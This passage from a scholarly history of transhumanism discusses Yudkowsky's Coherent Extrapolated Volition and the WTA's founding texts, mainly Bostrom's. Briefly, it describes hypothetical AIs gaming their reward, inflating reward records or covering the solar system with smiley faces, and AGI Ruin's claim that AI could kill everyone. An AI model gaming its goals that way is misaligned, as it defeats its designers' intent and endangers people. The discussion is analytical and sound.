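Over the next few years, Yudkowsky kept the same aim and worked on how to achieve it. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered "educated guesses" about life after the singularity, a subject he had called futile two years earlier. In 1999 he published a long set of questions and answers on the meaning of life, which developed his interim goal of 1996. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies, money and work needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to do it. He and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and he then marked much of the plan as obsolete. "The Singularitarian Principles", also from 2000, defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. These texts treat the arrival of superintelligence as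 the goal and leave it to the superintelligence to decide what to do afterwards.

Yudkowsky later disowned this position. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that at sixteen he had made "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked". He had believed that he only needed to create a powerful self-improving machine "and wave it cheerily on its way", and he did not admit that there was a problem until he was twenty. According to an anonymous, second-hand account on a wiki page called *The Singularity*, he also described the meaning-of-life text as the greatest mistake he ever made and put a warning at the top.

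His first long attempt at a solution was *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a design for a superintelligence whose goals would be good for humanity and remain so. He no longer expected a machine to find good goals unaided, but he did not want programmers to dictate a final list either. The AI would treat what they told it about its goals as fallible evidence of what they were trying to describe. It could then notice and correct for their mistakes and personal prejudices. He also imagined a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would run the physical world somewhat as an operating system runs a computer and prevent anyone from harming others against their will.

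In a series of autobiographical blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky described how slowly he had changed his mind. He had begun to study the morality of machines as a kind of insurance, in case a smarter mind did not discover the right values, though he still thought it probably would. He gave up that belief when he came to see a powerful AI as an optimisation process, something that steers the future towards whatever target its design contains. More intelligence makes the steering more accurate but does not improve the target. He also concluded that the machine he had first wanted to build could have killed everyone.

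By 2004 Yudkowsky had simple examples of how an AI might pursue goals its programmers hadn't intended. If they rewarded it by pressing a button whenever it pleased people, it might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. If they trained it to make humans smile, it might cover the solar system with "tiny smiley faces". He thought the hardest task was designing goals that would survive the AI rewriting itself and still mean what the programmers intended. He considered choosing the goals easier, but thought people could get that wrong too, and he wrote the 2004 paper to say what he would choose.

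### What Fred wants

Yudkowsky introduces his proposal with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hardly helped him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and the choice he would make with the right information, box B, his volition.

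In this case the step from one to the other is so short that people simply say Fred wants box B, without noticing the step. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of a computer, and someone asks him what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He would need years of teaching before he could answer, what he learned might depend on chance events, and he might not recognise the man he had become. Even so, some of his present wishes bear on the question. He doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

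A Friendly AI would therefore have to work out volitions from detailed knowledge of people's minds. Yudkowsky named three quantities that it should keep track of, and warned that they were provisional:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has some spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you would refuse the banana when offered it, but complain if you did not get it, your volition is muddled.
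- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. At a short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance you would need a long education first, and at a long distance you would find the result incomprehensible.

The AI would estimate what each person would want after four changes, which Yudkowsky described in deliberately poetic terms.

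1. *If we knew more.* The AI corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's belief about the diamond.
2. *If we thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a method with three ropes and a teddy bear.
3. *If we were more the people we wished we were.* The AI gives less weight to desires that people would rather not have.
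4. *If we had grown up farther together.* The AI models how people would influence one another, since nobody's character develops alone.

He illustrated the third change with a darker story about Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect others, but an AI able to examine his mind finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to become a person who hates nobody, and that a Fred with less hatred would look back on the plan in horror. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. He uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for what, being human, we wish we were, and he wanted the AI to serve the second. Huxley's phrase about man transcending himself while remaining man would describe this aim well, although Yudkowsky did not cite it.

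Fred's case also shows why the method is dangerous when people use it, since politicians and relatives often claim to know what someone really wants. Yudkowsky accepted this, and held that if Fred hears a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should let the matter rest. He thought an AI needed different precautions because it might predict people far better than they can, and because obeying Fred could kill him. In his view, a machine that warned Fred his wish was fatal and then granted it on his orders would be little better than a murderer. This argument justifies refusing a fatal wish, but it is less clear that it justifies acting on a person's predicted views instead of his stated ones.

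### Acting only where wishes agree

The AI would then compare the results for everyone alive. Individual volitions cohere when many people strongly want the same thing, few strongly oppose it, and their wishes have little spread or muddle. A clear, strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

The AI would act only where people's wishes agreed. A page on LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded, also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes his later clarification that "coherent" means the AI should act on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, not that all of them necessarily do. Where people might develop in several directions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose for them. If the whole calculation became too chaotic, a young AI would leave the question pending, call a programmer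 or shut itself down instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky also wanted to require much more agreement for bringing things about than for preventing them. He thought a warning from a wiser self should carry weight even when we cannot understand it. In his example, our distant descendants have an 80 per cent chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He did not think this was a good reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but he thought it probably was a reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

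The AI would not need a perfect model of anyone. It might establish with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would support some measure, which could be enough for what Yudkowsky called "emergency first aid". Yudkowsky also meant coherent extrapolated volition only as a starting point, an "initial dynamic" for determining what humanity would want to come next, which might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all.

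Two days after writing the paper, he realised that he had confused this starting point with a place to live, and he left the correction in the text. The rules that required more agreement to act than to prevent action suited a society that people would live in. In a starting point they could do harm, because a requirement to compromise makes itself very hard to replace. He therefore stopped treating these rules as a fixed part of the proposal. Only a strong agreement could rewrite the system, but it could change every part.

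Yudkowsky suggested that the place to live should have a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, and no management of individual lives. He observed that one of the present background rules is that people grow old, weaken and die, the opposite of what he would have chosen. But he discouraged such speculation as a distraction from the technical work. Members of SL4, the mailing list where his followers discussed the singularity, had to donate to the Singularity Institute before they could argue about the world that the proposal would produce. A donation of $10 allowed them to argue for 48 hours, and $1,000 allowed them to argue until the singularity.

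### Why programmers should not choose humanity's values

In Yudkowsky's experience, most people who proposed values for AI offered a short list of moral principles. He gave two reasons against such lists. First, a principle like "protect people from harm" makes sense to a human student, who already has human emotions and fills in whatever the teacher leaves out, but a machine has nothing to fill the gaps with. Second, even a perfect transfer would lose everything that was not on the list. If human motives are a sum of components *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on up to perhaps *U*₂₄₅, he argued, an AI with versions of the first ten will disregard the other 235. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", for example, robots protect people from all pain and danger and take away their liberty in the process.

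He also expected moral views to keep improving. Americans still alive in 2004 could remember when black passengers had to sit at the back of the bus, and he thought some ordinary practice of his own day would probably look as bad to later generations. An AI with the values of 2004 would preserve that practice forever. He had not seen any other proposal that allowed for its author having chosen the wrong principles.

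Yudkowsky's main political motive was fairness. He called AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. To test this, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build a superintelligence and honestly afraid of ruining the future of Islam. He then asked what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew, as he was, in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they could only recommend something he might accept, such as relying on a wiser version of himself and including the whole world. Yudkowsky decided to take that advice. He hoped that such a rule would also give people less reason to fight over who built the superintelligence.

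The thought experiment shows how opponents could agree on a procedure, provided each suspects he may be wrong. A believer certain of his revelation has no reason to submit it to six billion other people. Yudkowsky knew he was assuming unusual caution, but argued that programmers without it would fail at the technical problem anyway and kill everyone. He worried more about well-meaning university researchers with venture capital than about terrorists.

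These motives are humanist in the sense used since Huxley. Human wishes are the scheme's only source of value, and a religious rule affects the outcome only to the extent that people would still want it after learning more. Yudkowsky considered it an advantage that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god, even a humane external god". He expected people's actual votes to take over gradually as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

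The scheme fits less well with the humanist belief that people should reason their way to a better future. Until direct voting began, the AI would do most of the reasoning, and Yudkowsky thought it should not argue with people or even show them how it had reached its conclusions. He wanted to protect their independence, because he thought they would stop developing their own philosophies if they could consult their own volition about everything. But people could not check reasoning they were not shown. Samantha Atkins, one of the early readers whose questions he printed, objected that the AI would be an alien "gift" to fix what humanity could not. He replied that humans would have built it and paid for it, so humanity would be solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". He wanted it to give people time to grow up.

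### Objections to coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky allowed from the start that people might want different things, however much they knew. There might then be nothing that humanity as a whole could be said to want, in which case the AI should stop without forcing a result. But he expected a good deal of agreement, because many disputes depend on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning, which the first two changes would remove. He also argued that opposing hatreds, such as those between Israelis and Palestinians, cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi or Martin Luther King, add up.

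The argument about hatred works only when the two sides are about equal. If a large majority despises a small minority, the majority's wishes reinforce one another. Yudkowsky raised a similar case, in which only a fifth of humanity turns out to care about being good. The rest might pass a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, because the voters would lose nothing by it. He called this "a real possibility".

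Christian Rovner, another of his questioners, found that alarming and wanted some rights that no vote could override. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that a programmer who wrote his own list into the AI would be taking over the world. If he wrote down ten rights himself, he expected to get at least three wrong. He preferred as a safeguard a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. His rule was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the first version failed, the programmers could try another, but he would trust nobody who needed more than three attempts.

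A Last Judge might stop an atrocity, but would have to distinguish it from moral progress that only looks monstrous. Yudkowsky thought that some part of any good future would horrify people today, as the America of 2000 would have shocked even most abolitionists of 1800. He did not say how the judge could tell the difference, and he left the question of whether a judge was needed at all to later theory.

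Another dispute concerns whose wishes should count. The volition of a six-month-old baby, taken alone, might not include growing into an adult human, and people with Alzheimer's disease might not want what others would call a rescue. Yudkowsky therefore rejected an AI that would act on each individual's wishes separately. He proposed starting with the billions of people alive and letting them decide together whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. He argued that a collective system could later become an individual one, but not the reverse, because an individual system would give people no way to vote for the change.

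This keeps more options open, but it settles in advance whose wishes count. Chimpanzees, future people and any conscious machines would depend entirely on human goodwill. The result might be generous to them if enough humans cared, but otherwise nobody in the initial group would represent their interests. The programmers cannot avoid this choice by consulting everyone affected, because they have to decide who is affected before they can ask. Yudkowsky acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers would also have to decide how much weight to give a person's conflicting impulses and how far to extrapolate, and different choices might lead to different futures.

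Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who had chronicled the Extropians, objected to the extrapolation itself. He thought that nobody could check what people would want if they were wiser, and that the answer might have little to do with the people who exist. In 2004 he favoured teaching an AI a few broad values, which he summed up as joy, growth and choice. In 2010 he proposed an alternative called coherent aggregated volition, which combines the goals and beliefs people actually hold into a set that is consistent, fairly simple, supported by evidence and as close as possible to what everyone started with.

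Goertzel's method is easier to test, because people can say whether the combined set resembles their own views. It also gives the AI less room to overrule them, but it retains more of their present errors. If most people in 1800 had gone through the procedure, the result would have stayed close to the morality of 1800, except for the parts that evidence and consistency could remove. Yudkowsky had introduced extrapolation to avoid this problem.

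Goertzel (2015) found an elitist strain in Yudkowsky's thinking because it implied that a small group might do best to develop advanced AI in secret. Yudkowsky did insist in the 2004 paper that programmers have no special moral privileges. But they would still choose the starting point, and the rest of humanity would have to trust that they had kept their promise.

Yudkowsky came to think that coherent extrapolated volition was out of reach for the foreseeable future. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he judged it unworkable for a first attempt, because what an AI would have to learn about human values was too strange and complicated for anyone to teach correctly without a chance to start again. He thought it would also be very hard to build the alternative he considered, an AI that does not fully share human values but lets people correct it.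 He objected to the proposal's difficulty, which he had already admitted in 2004, and not to its aim.

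## The World Transhumanist Association and enhancement for everyone, 1998–2008

In early 1998, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of every political persuasion. Bostrom was at the London School of Economics, and Pearce had written *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a plan to abolish suffering through biotechnology. The association came to stand for the view that everyone should have the chance to become posthuman, though its members disagreed about whether markets or governments were more likely to provide that chance.

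### Why the movement got a second organisation

The Extropy Institute already had a magazine, conferences and a busy mailing list, but it also had critics. IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a history from a think tank close to the association, records that the writer Paulina Borsook debated Max More on *Wired* magazine's website in 1996 and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. Bostrom and Pearce wanted an umbrella body for transhumanists across the political spectrum. They also wanted academics to respect transhumanism, and they wanted it to be free of the cultishness that critics had seen in earlier gatherings.

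In *Announcement*, an email of 2 February, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the association aimed to turn transhumanism "into a mainstream academic discipline". It would publish a journal, organise conferences and inform the public about the risks of new technologies as well as their benefits. In the essay *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) presented transhumanism as correcting an assumption made by futurologists and political thinkers, that wealth, tools and culture could change while human nature stayed the same. Socialists can reject this assumption as easily as libertarians, so rejecting it was a good basis for a broad organisation.

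Bostrom (1999), in *WTA Update 3*, reported that the association had 466 members on 20 February 1999, up from 275 the previous October. According to *WTA Update 2*, the next steps were to reach the media beyond the internet and to win over academics and scientists. In 2001, Bostrom met James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, and Mark Walker, a philosopher who edited the association's journal. Hughes became secretary, and the association adopted a constitution under which its members elected the board. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all the work.

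The Extropy Institute had about 360 paid-up members in 1995. Comparing membership numbers overstates the association's relative support, because Bostrom had promised free membership at the start, and joining for free shows less commitment than paying. The association's academic success is harder to judge. It produced a peer-reviewed journal, and philosophers took up human enhancement, but Jonathan Glover had published a careful book on the subject in 1984, so the association seems to have joined that debate more than started it.

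### The Transhumanist Declaration

The association's founding statement began as a draft that Bostrom (1998), in *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, put out for comment on 27 March. It had seven clauses:

1. Technology will radically change humanity. It should become feasible to redesign the human condition, including ageing, the limits of human and artificial intellects, psychology that nobody chose, suffering, and confinement to Earth.
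2. People should make a serious effort to understand these developments and their long-term consequences.
3. People who are generally open to new technology have a better chance of turning it to their advantage than people who try to ban it.
4. Those who wish to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities, and their control over nature, have a moral right to do so.
5. It would be tragic to lose the benefits through "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions". It would also be tragic if intelligent life went extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies.
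6. People need forums for rational debate and a social order in which they can carry out responsible decisions.
7. Transhumanists support scientific humanism. Most of them believe in individual freedom, but transhumanism itself is politically neutral.

The fifth clause describes both prohibition and extinction as tragedies. Extinction would be much worse, because a later generation can repeal a ban. Still, anyone who endorsed the text had to take extinction seriously.

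A subscriber posting as T0Morrow, almost certainly Tom W. Bell of *Extropy*, immediately objected to the seventh clause, pointing out that transhumanists could not be neutral towards a political movement that wanted to ban scientific research. He suggested saying only that they supported no particular politician, party or platform. Bostrom added this wording three days after the first draft, but kept "politically neutral" as well. He also committed transhumanists to the well-being of "all sentience", including artificial intellects, animals and any extraterrestrials, and wrote that most of them believed in individual freedom and the free market.

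T0Morrow was right, because a moral right to enhancement is a political demand, and the association could at most promise not to take sides between parties. Mentioning the free market also fit poorly with welcoming people from across the political spectrum. The neutrality sentence no longer mentioned the free market by January 2002, when another subscriber quoted it. The association adopted a revised Declaration later that year.

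Bostrom (1998), in *Transhumanist Declaration*, announced on 8 April that a version of the declaration was ready that "will have to do for now". In another email that month, he discussed how to define transhumanism. More's 1990 definition had called for speeding up the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. Bostrom thought reaching the goal was much more important than reaching it a couple of years sooner, though he knew how much misery each year of delay would cause. He wanted transhumanists to be "sane, responsible drivers" and proposed a definition that did not mention speed.

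The text changed most in March 2009, when the board of the association, by then called Humanity+, adopted an eight-clause version. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 2009) includes a note that lists 22 people who wrote the 1998 original, including More, his wife Natasha Vita-More and Tom Morrow. Leading Extropians had therefore helped to write the first statement of an organisation that was meant to look less like their own.

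The 2009 Transhumanist Declaration was more cautious about the future than the earlier version. The earlier version said humanity "will be radically changed" by technology, while the 2009 text said it "stands to be profoundly affected" and added that "not all change is progress". The new version dropped the argument that openness works better than bans, and it made reducing existential risks an urgent priority that deserved heavy funding. It still supported wide personal choice over enhancement, and gave examples including memory aids, life extension and cryonics. It also called on policymakers to respect individual rights, show solidarity with people everywhere and consider future generations.

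The revised Transhumanist Declaration no longer included the reference to humanism or the promise of neutrality. Max More had likewise removed the mention of humanists from his Principles in 2003. Leaving humanism out of the Declaration suited religious members, such as the Mormon group that had affiliated in July 2006. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* states that nobody needs a secular worldview to embrace the text. Yet the revised version's concern for everyone's dignity and interests is closer to ordinary humanism than most of the 1998 draft, which was mainly about technology and the freedom to use it.

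### The FAQ and the claim to extend humanism

Members stated the connection with humanism more fully in the Transhumanist FAQ. Bostrom wrote the first version in 1999 with help from many others, and close to a hundred people had contributed by the time Bostrom (2003) completed version 2.1 at Oxford. The FAQ defines transhumanism both as a movement whose members hold that people can and should use reason to improve the human condition in fundamental ways, and as the study of the promises, dangers and ethics of the technologies involved. The second definition suited the academic aim, since a scholar could take part in the study without being sure about the movement's views.

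Bostrom wrote that transhumanism drew partly on humanism and could be seen as "an extension" of it. In his account, humanists care about individuals and think people can make things better through rational thinking, freedom, tolerance, democracy and concern for others. Transhumanists agree, he argued, but also emphasise what people could become. He reasoned that if people may use rational means to improve the world around them, they may also use them to improve the human organism, and not only through education and culture.

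This argument needs a further premise, because people can accept that the world needs improving and still think human nature should stay as it is. Bostrom's premise was that the valuable things about us are our aspirations, ideals and experiences and the kinds of lives we lead, not our shape or the details of our biology. Critics attacked this premise over the following years, and Bostrom answered them by defending posthuman dignity.

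Bostrom measured progress by autonomy, meaning by whether more people could shape their lives according to their own deepest values. He concluded that people must be free to remain unenhanced. More had left these people out of his letter to Mother Nature. Bostrom also condemned the old eugenics for its coercion and its assumptions about race and class. He thought that parents might have a moral duty to use safe genetic methods for a child's health, but that the state should leave this to their consciences except in extreme cases, such as a modification that would clearly harm the child.

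Bostrom wanted to encourage enhancements that are good for a person whatever other people have, such as better health and clearer thinking, and give less emphasis to those that mostly help a person compete, such as greater height. If everybody grew ten centimetres taller, nobody would gain an advantage.

The organisation later gave the Extropians more of the credit for the FAQ. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, a later edition, names the Extropy Institute as a source for the first version and traces the formal definition to More. Bostrom's acknowledgements also list More among the contributors to the definition. The evidence that Extropian ideas passed into the association is strong because both sides recorded it.

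### Bostrom's argument for exploring posthuman life

The FAQ covers what transhumanists want but only briefly covers why posthuman lives would be worth having. Bostrom took up this question in his 2003 essay *Transhumanist Values*, where he listed five kinds of limit so familiar that people hardly notice them.

- *Lifespan.* Seven or eight decades are too short for many worthwhile projects, and "even tortoises do better than that." Beethoven and Goethe might have turned into grumpy old men if they had lived on in good health, but they might also have reached a maturity that nobody can now imagine.
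- *Intellect.* Nobody can visualise a 200-dimensional sphere or remember every book in the Library of Congress. Philosophers may have failed to settle the great questions because they are not clever enough.
- *The body.* Vaccines already improve the immune system. If the mind is a kind of computation, people might one day run on computers and keep back-up copies of themselves.
- *Senses and special faculties.* Some animals have sonar or can sense magnetic fields. Humans have music and a sense of humour, and there may be other faculties of this sort that no creature has yet had.
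- *Mood and self-control.* Good and bad events seem to have little lasting effect on how happy people are, and many fail even to lose weight or give up smoking.

Bostrom introduced this list by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendship, and humans may be just as unable to form a realistic idea of what posthumans would think and care about. He concluded that the lives open to us are a tiny part of all physically possible lives, and thought it "not farfetched" that some of the others are extremely valuable. For him, the core transhumanist value is having the opportunity to explore those other lives.

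One objection is that values we cannot understand are not our values, so we have no reason to pursue them. Bostrom answered with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that your values are the things you would want to want if you were perfectly acquainted with them and thinking about them as clearly as possible. This theory is dispositional because your values depend on how you would respond under certain conditions, not only on what you feel now.

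Suppose a woman has never heard a string quartet and has no wish to hear one. On Lewis's theory, quartets are already a value for her if she would want to enjoy them once she knew them well. Bostrom suggested that some posthuman ways of living may likewise be values for us now, because of our current dispositions, although we cannot yet appreciate them. Pursuing them would help humans realise their own ideals, some of which may lie beyond the reach of human biology, without requiring anyone to prefer posthumans to humans.

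### Whether the step from Lewis goes through

Bostrom's argument succeeds in showing a possibility, which is all he claimed for it. If values depend on what we would want under ideal conditions, as Lewis's theory holds, we may well have values that we do not recognise, because our conditions are far from ideal. But under the same theory, people who became perfectly acquainted with posthuman life might want nothing to do with it. Bostrom can use Lewis's theory to answer the charge that transhumanists ask us to abandon our values for alien ones, but the theory provides no evidence that any posthuman life is good.

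The woman who has never heard a quartet can become acquainted with one by listening, but people would need abilities that, as Bostrom himself said, they do not have in order to know a posthuman life from the inside. A change large enough to give them those abilities might also change what they want to want. If they then approved of their new lives, nobody could tell whether they had understood something or had simply become different. Their approval would not settle whether the change was good, because an operation that made every patient grateful for it would also win approval, whatever else it did to them.

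The chimpanzee example makes this problem worse. It is good evidence that a mind can miss whole areas of value, but it does not show that those values are the mind's own. Philosophy is probably not a value for a chimpanzee, because an animal that could be perfectly acquainted with philosophy would hardly be the same animal.

Bostrom saw part of the difficulty, accepting that some ways of being might be so different from ours that none of us could live them and still be the same person. He compared this with old doubts about whether a purified soul in heaven would be the person who died. He thought that adding capacities threatens a person's identity less than removing them, as long as she keeps her most important memories, activities and feelings. People might also accept losing some parts of themselves if other parts flourished. He recommended a "careful, incremental exploration", in which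 people would learn what the options meant as they went.

Small steps help, because someone who has taken one can compare her new life with her old one and tell others about it. But the problem remains, since a hundred steps that each seem harmless could lead to a result that the person who took the first would have rejected. This leaves a reason to explore, which Bostrom named as the core value, but that is weaker than a reason to become posthuman. Its strength depends on what people would have to give up and whether they could turn back.

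A year later, Yudkowsky based coherent extrapolated volition on a similar idea, but he wanted a machine to work out the answer. Bostrom left people to find out for themselves, so nobody had to trust a machine's prediction. The risk was that an explorer could make a mistake she couldn't undo.

### Three conditions, and what follows from them

Bostrom named three conditions for exploring the posthuman realm. The first, which he called "nonnegotiable", is *global security*, above all against existential risks, which would end intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects. The second is *technological progress*, since education and social reform can do only so much about ageing or a limited memory. The third is *wide access*. He thought everybody should ideally have the opportunity to become posthuman, and that it was not enough for only a few people to do so.

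He argued that wide access would be fairer, reduce inequality, relieve suffering, win support for the project and lead people to explore more of the possibilities. It would also improve readers' own chances of getting the technology, and those of the people they love. This appeal to self-interest works on most readers but is weak for the very rich, who can expect to get the technology whether or not anyone else does.

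He also argued that wide access is, other things being equal, a reason to move "as quickly as possible", because about 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman. This is in tension with his 1998 advice about responsible driving. In principle, his ranking of the conditions resolves the tension, because security comes first. But he did not say how long a delay people should accept for a given reduction in risk, and transhumanists who worried about AI later argued about that question.

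Bostrom insisted that as many living people as possible should have the opportunity to become posthuman, though he allowed that we might prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be better. He imagined someone painlessly killing all six billion people then alive and immediately replacing them with six billion very similar ones. He thought this would be plainly wrong because "human beings are not disposable". For similar reasons, he did not want new posthumans merely to be added to the existing population, and still less to replace it. Moravec and Minsky, by contrast, had been content for robots to inherit the Earth as our children.

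He derived the remaining values from these conditions. People should choose their own enhancements, because they have different ideas of improvement and because the eugenics movement and the Soviet Union had shown how badly central plans to improve people turn out. Before making irreversible choices, they should become wiser through research, open debate, Hanson's betting markets and perhaps drugs that improve thinking. Peace, arms control and better surveillance would support global security. Anti-ageing medicine would save the most lives in rich countries, and cryonics, though a long shot, offers "better odds than cremation or burial".

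Besides the usual objections to racism and sexism, Bostrom gave a specifically transhumanist argument against prejudice. He reasoned that humanity may one day divide into different kinds of being, so people should start now to extend their moral concern to minds unlike their own.

Bostrom did not explain in the essay who would pay for wide access. In the FAQ, he partly answered this by noting that new technologies usually become cheaper, as computers did, and that even in the poorest countries millions of people have benefited from vaccines and penicillin. But he admitted that the first people to buy greater intelligence could use it to become even richer. If a society found the resulting inequality unacceptable, he preferred progressive taxes and public services, such as "genetic enhancements covered by social security", to a ban. Because he recommended these measures only on that condition,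 libertarians could stay in the association.

### Hughes's democratic transhumanism

In the conference paper *The Politics of Transhumanism*, James Hughes (2001) wrote that contemporary transhumanism had grown out of "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and shared its militant libertarianism. He thought some members of the World Transhumanist Association were building a broader liberal democratic philosophy there. When he sent the paper to a transhumanist mailing list in January 2002, he argued that transhumanists should distance themselves from their "anarcho-capitalist roots", and that they would also attract a larger audience if they used government to make enhancement fair, safe and effective.

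Several subscribers objected. Natasha Vita-More told Hughes that his account of the movement's origins was incorrect, because the movement had drawn on people of many countries and political backgrounds, such as FM-2030. Yudkowsky disputed Hughes's charge that Extropians dismissed catastrophic risks because they believed in the singularity, which Hughes had called a "millennial apocalyptic". Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who had helped write the FAQ, disagreed with Hughes's conclusions but thought the paper was an important attempt to raise the level of political discussion.

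Vita-More and Hughes were partly talking about different periods. Haldane and Bernal had been socialists, and Hughes (2006) himself later said that transhumanist ideas had belonged to the political left before the Extropy Institute combined them with libertarianism. Hughes's description is more accurate for the 1990s, and More's recollections support it.

The subscriber who quoted the Declaration reasoned that because libertarians let people do whatever does not harm others, transhumanists who are not libertarians must think that society may forbid some enhancements that harm nobody else. This does not follow, because libertarians also object to taxation. Someone can defend every adult's right to alter her own body and still want taxes to pay for enhancements for people who cannot afford them. The argument does apply to regulation, because a government that keeps a drug off the market until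 the drug is proven to work stops some adults from taking a risk that is mainly their own.

Hughes developed his position in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), where he argued that attitudes to altering the human body now form a third dimension of politics, beside the economic and cultural ones. The Extropians had supported enhancement, free markets and liberal views on culture. Hughes's democratic transhumanism replaced free markets with social democracy but kept the other two. He thought the posthuman future would be best if governments made sure that the technologies were safe and available to everyone, and respected each person's right to control her own body.

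The libertarian magazine *Reason* called the book "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded". Its review, *Trans-Human Expressway*, accepted Hughes's forecast that the century's main political conflict would be between transhumanists and bioconservatives, the transhumanists' name for people who oppose using technology to alter human nature. But it predicted that libertarians would win the future.

Libertarians had a good argument against regulatory delay, and they could cite Bostrom's figure of 150,000 deaths a day to support it. If a treatment for ageing works, people it could have saved die while regulators test it. Hughes had the better case on access. Falling prices help people eventually, but if an enhancement raises earnings, the first buyers can afford the next one before others have had the first. Governments and charities also paid for many of the vaccines that reached the poor, so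 vaccines are not a clear success for the market.

The association never made Hughes's programme its official position. In the FAQ, Bostrom listed democratic transhumanism as one of several currents, along with Extropianism, singularitarianism and "salon transhumanism", which was for people who enjoy long conversations about transhumanist ideas. Hughes commented on drafts of that edition, but its passage on taxes and public services did not necessarily come from him.

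It is also unclear how many members agreed with Hughes. In *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), a blogger complained that Hughes was presenting a guaranteed basic income as part of transhumanism, and claimed that only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists supported it. The blogger was hostile to the movement, but he was not a libertarian and had defended the same policy on a panel with Hughes in 2005.

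## Is transhumanism a form of humanism? The dispute of 2000–2010

Hughes and his libertarian opponents disagreed about who should pay for enhancement, but they agreed that anyone who cared about human welfare should want it. Between 2000 and 2010, several prominent writers outside the movement disputed this. Some thought transhumanists would destroy what humanists value, while others thought transhumanists had repeated humanism's old mistakes.

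### Life is good, at any age

Yudkowsky's short 2007 essay "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism" makes a simple case for continuity between humanism and transhumanism. He imagines an unconscious six-year-old girl on a railway line and a man of 45 with a debilitating but not fatal illness. Obviously it is good to save the girl and cure the man. Yudkowsky thinks both answers follow from one rule, that life and health are good and death and sickness are bad. He then applies the rule to a 95-year-old dying of old age and a 120-year-old who has begun to feel ill. He argues that if medicine could restore them to health, doing so would be good for the same reason.

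Someone who disagrees must add an exception to the rule, saying at what age life stops being good and why. Yudkowsky calls the transhumanist principle "simplified" because it has no exceptions and is therefore shorter. He claims only that more healthy life is better whenever it is possible, and leaves the question of how long people can live to experiment.

This is a strong argument about ageing. A humanist who would give penicillin to a woman of 70 has no obvious reason to refuse her a drug that would keep her well at 150. He may worry about cases the rule does not cover, such as when one person's treatment uses resources that others need, or when long lives leave less room for children. But then he is weighing one good against another, and need not claim that the old woman's life has become bad.

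The appeal to simplicity is weaker. In 2004 Yudkowsky himself warned that an AI given a short list of moral principles would disregard anything not on it. A short rule for people carries the same risk, and is better than a longer rule only if the longer one adds nothing.

Yudkowsky also tried to extend the rule to intelligence. In his example, a nine-year-old boy's IQ will fall from 120 to 110 unless someone protects him from lead or a brain disease. His sister has an IQ of 110, and a safe treatment could raise it to 120. Yudkowsky argued that if it is good to save the boy's ten points, it is also good to give his sister ten, and he saw no reason to stop at the top of the human range.

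The example is persuasive because it concerns an ability that people already value, and because the girl would still be recognisably herself. It does not help anyone decide whether to acquire a new sense, get rid of jealousy or join one of Bernal's compound minds. Those changes do not give people more of something they already have, so "more is better" does not apply to them. The essay supports longer, healthier lives and moderate gains in ability, but it leaves open most of what transhumanists meant by becoming posthuman.

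### Giving up dangerous research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought some of the technologies transhumanists hoped for were too dangerous to develop. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) pointed out that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines could copy themselves, so the damage from one accident could multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and well-guarded information, but people might need little more than knowledge to misuse the new technologies, so small groups could cause mass destruction. He did not expect defences to help, because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop.

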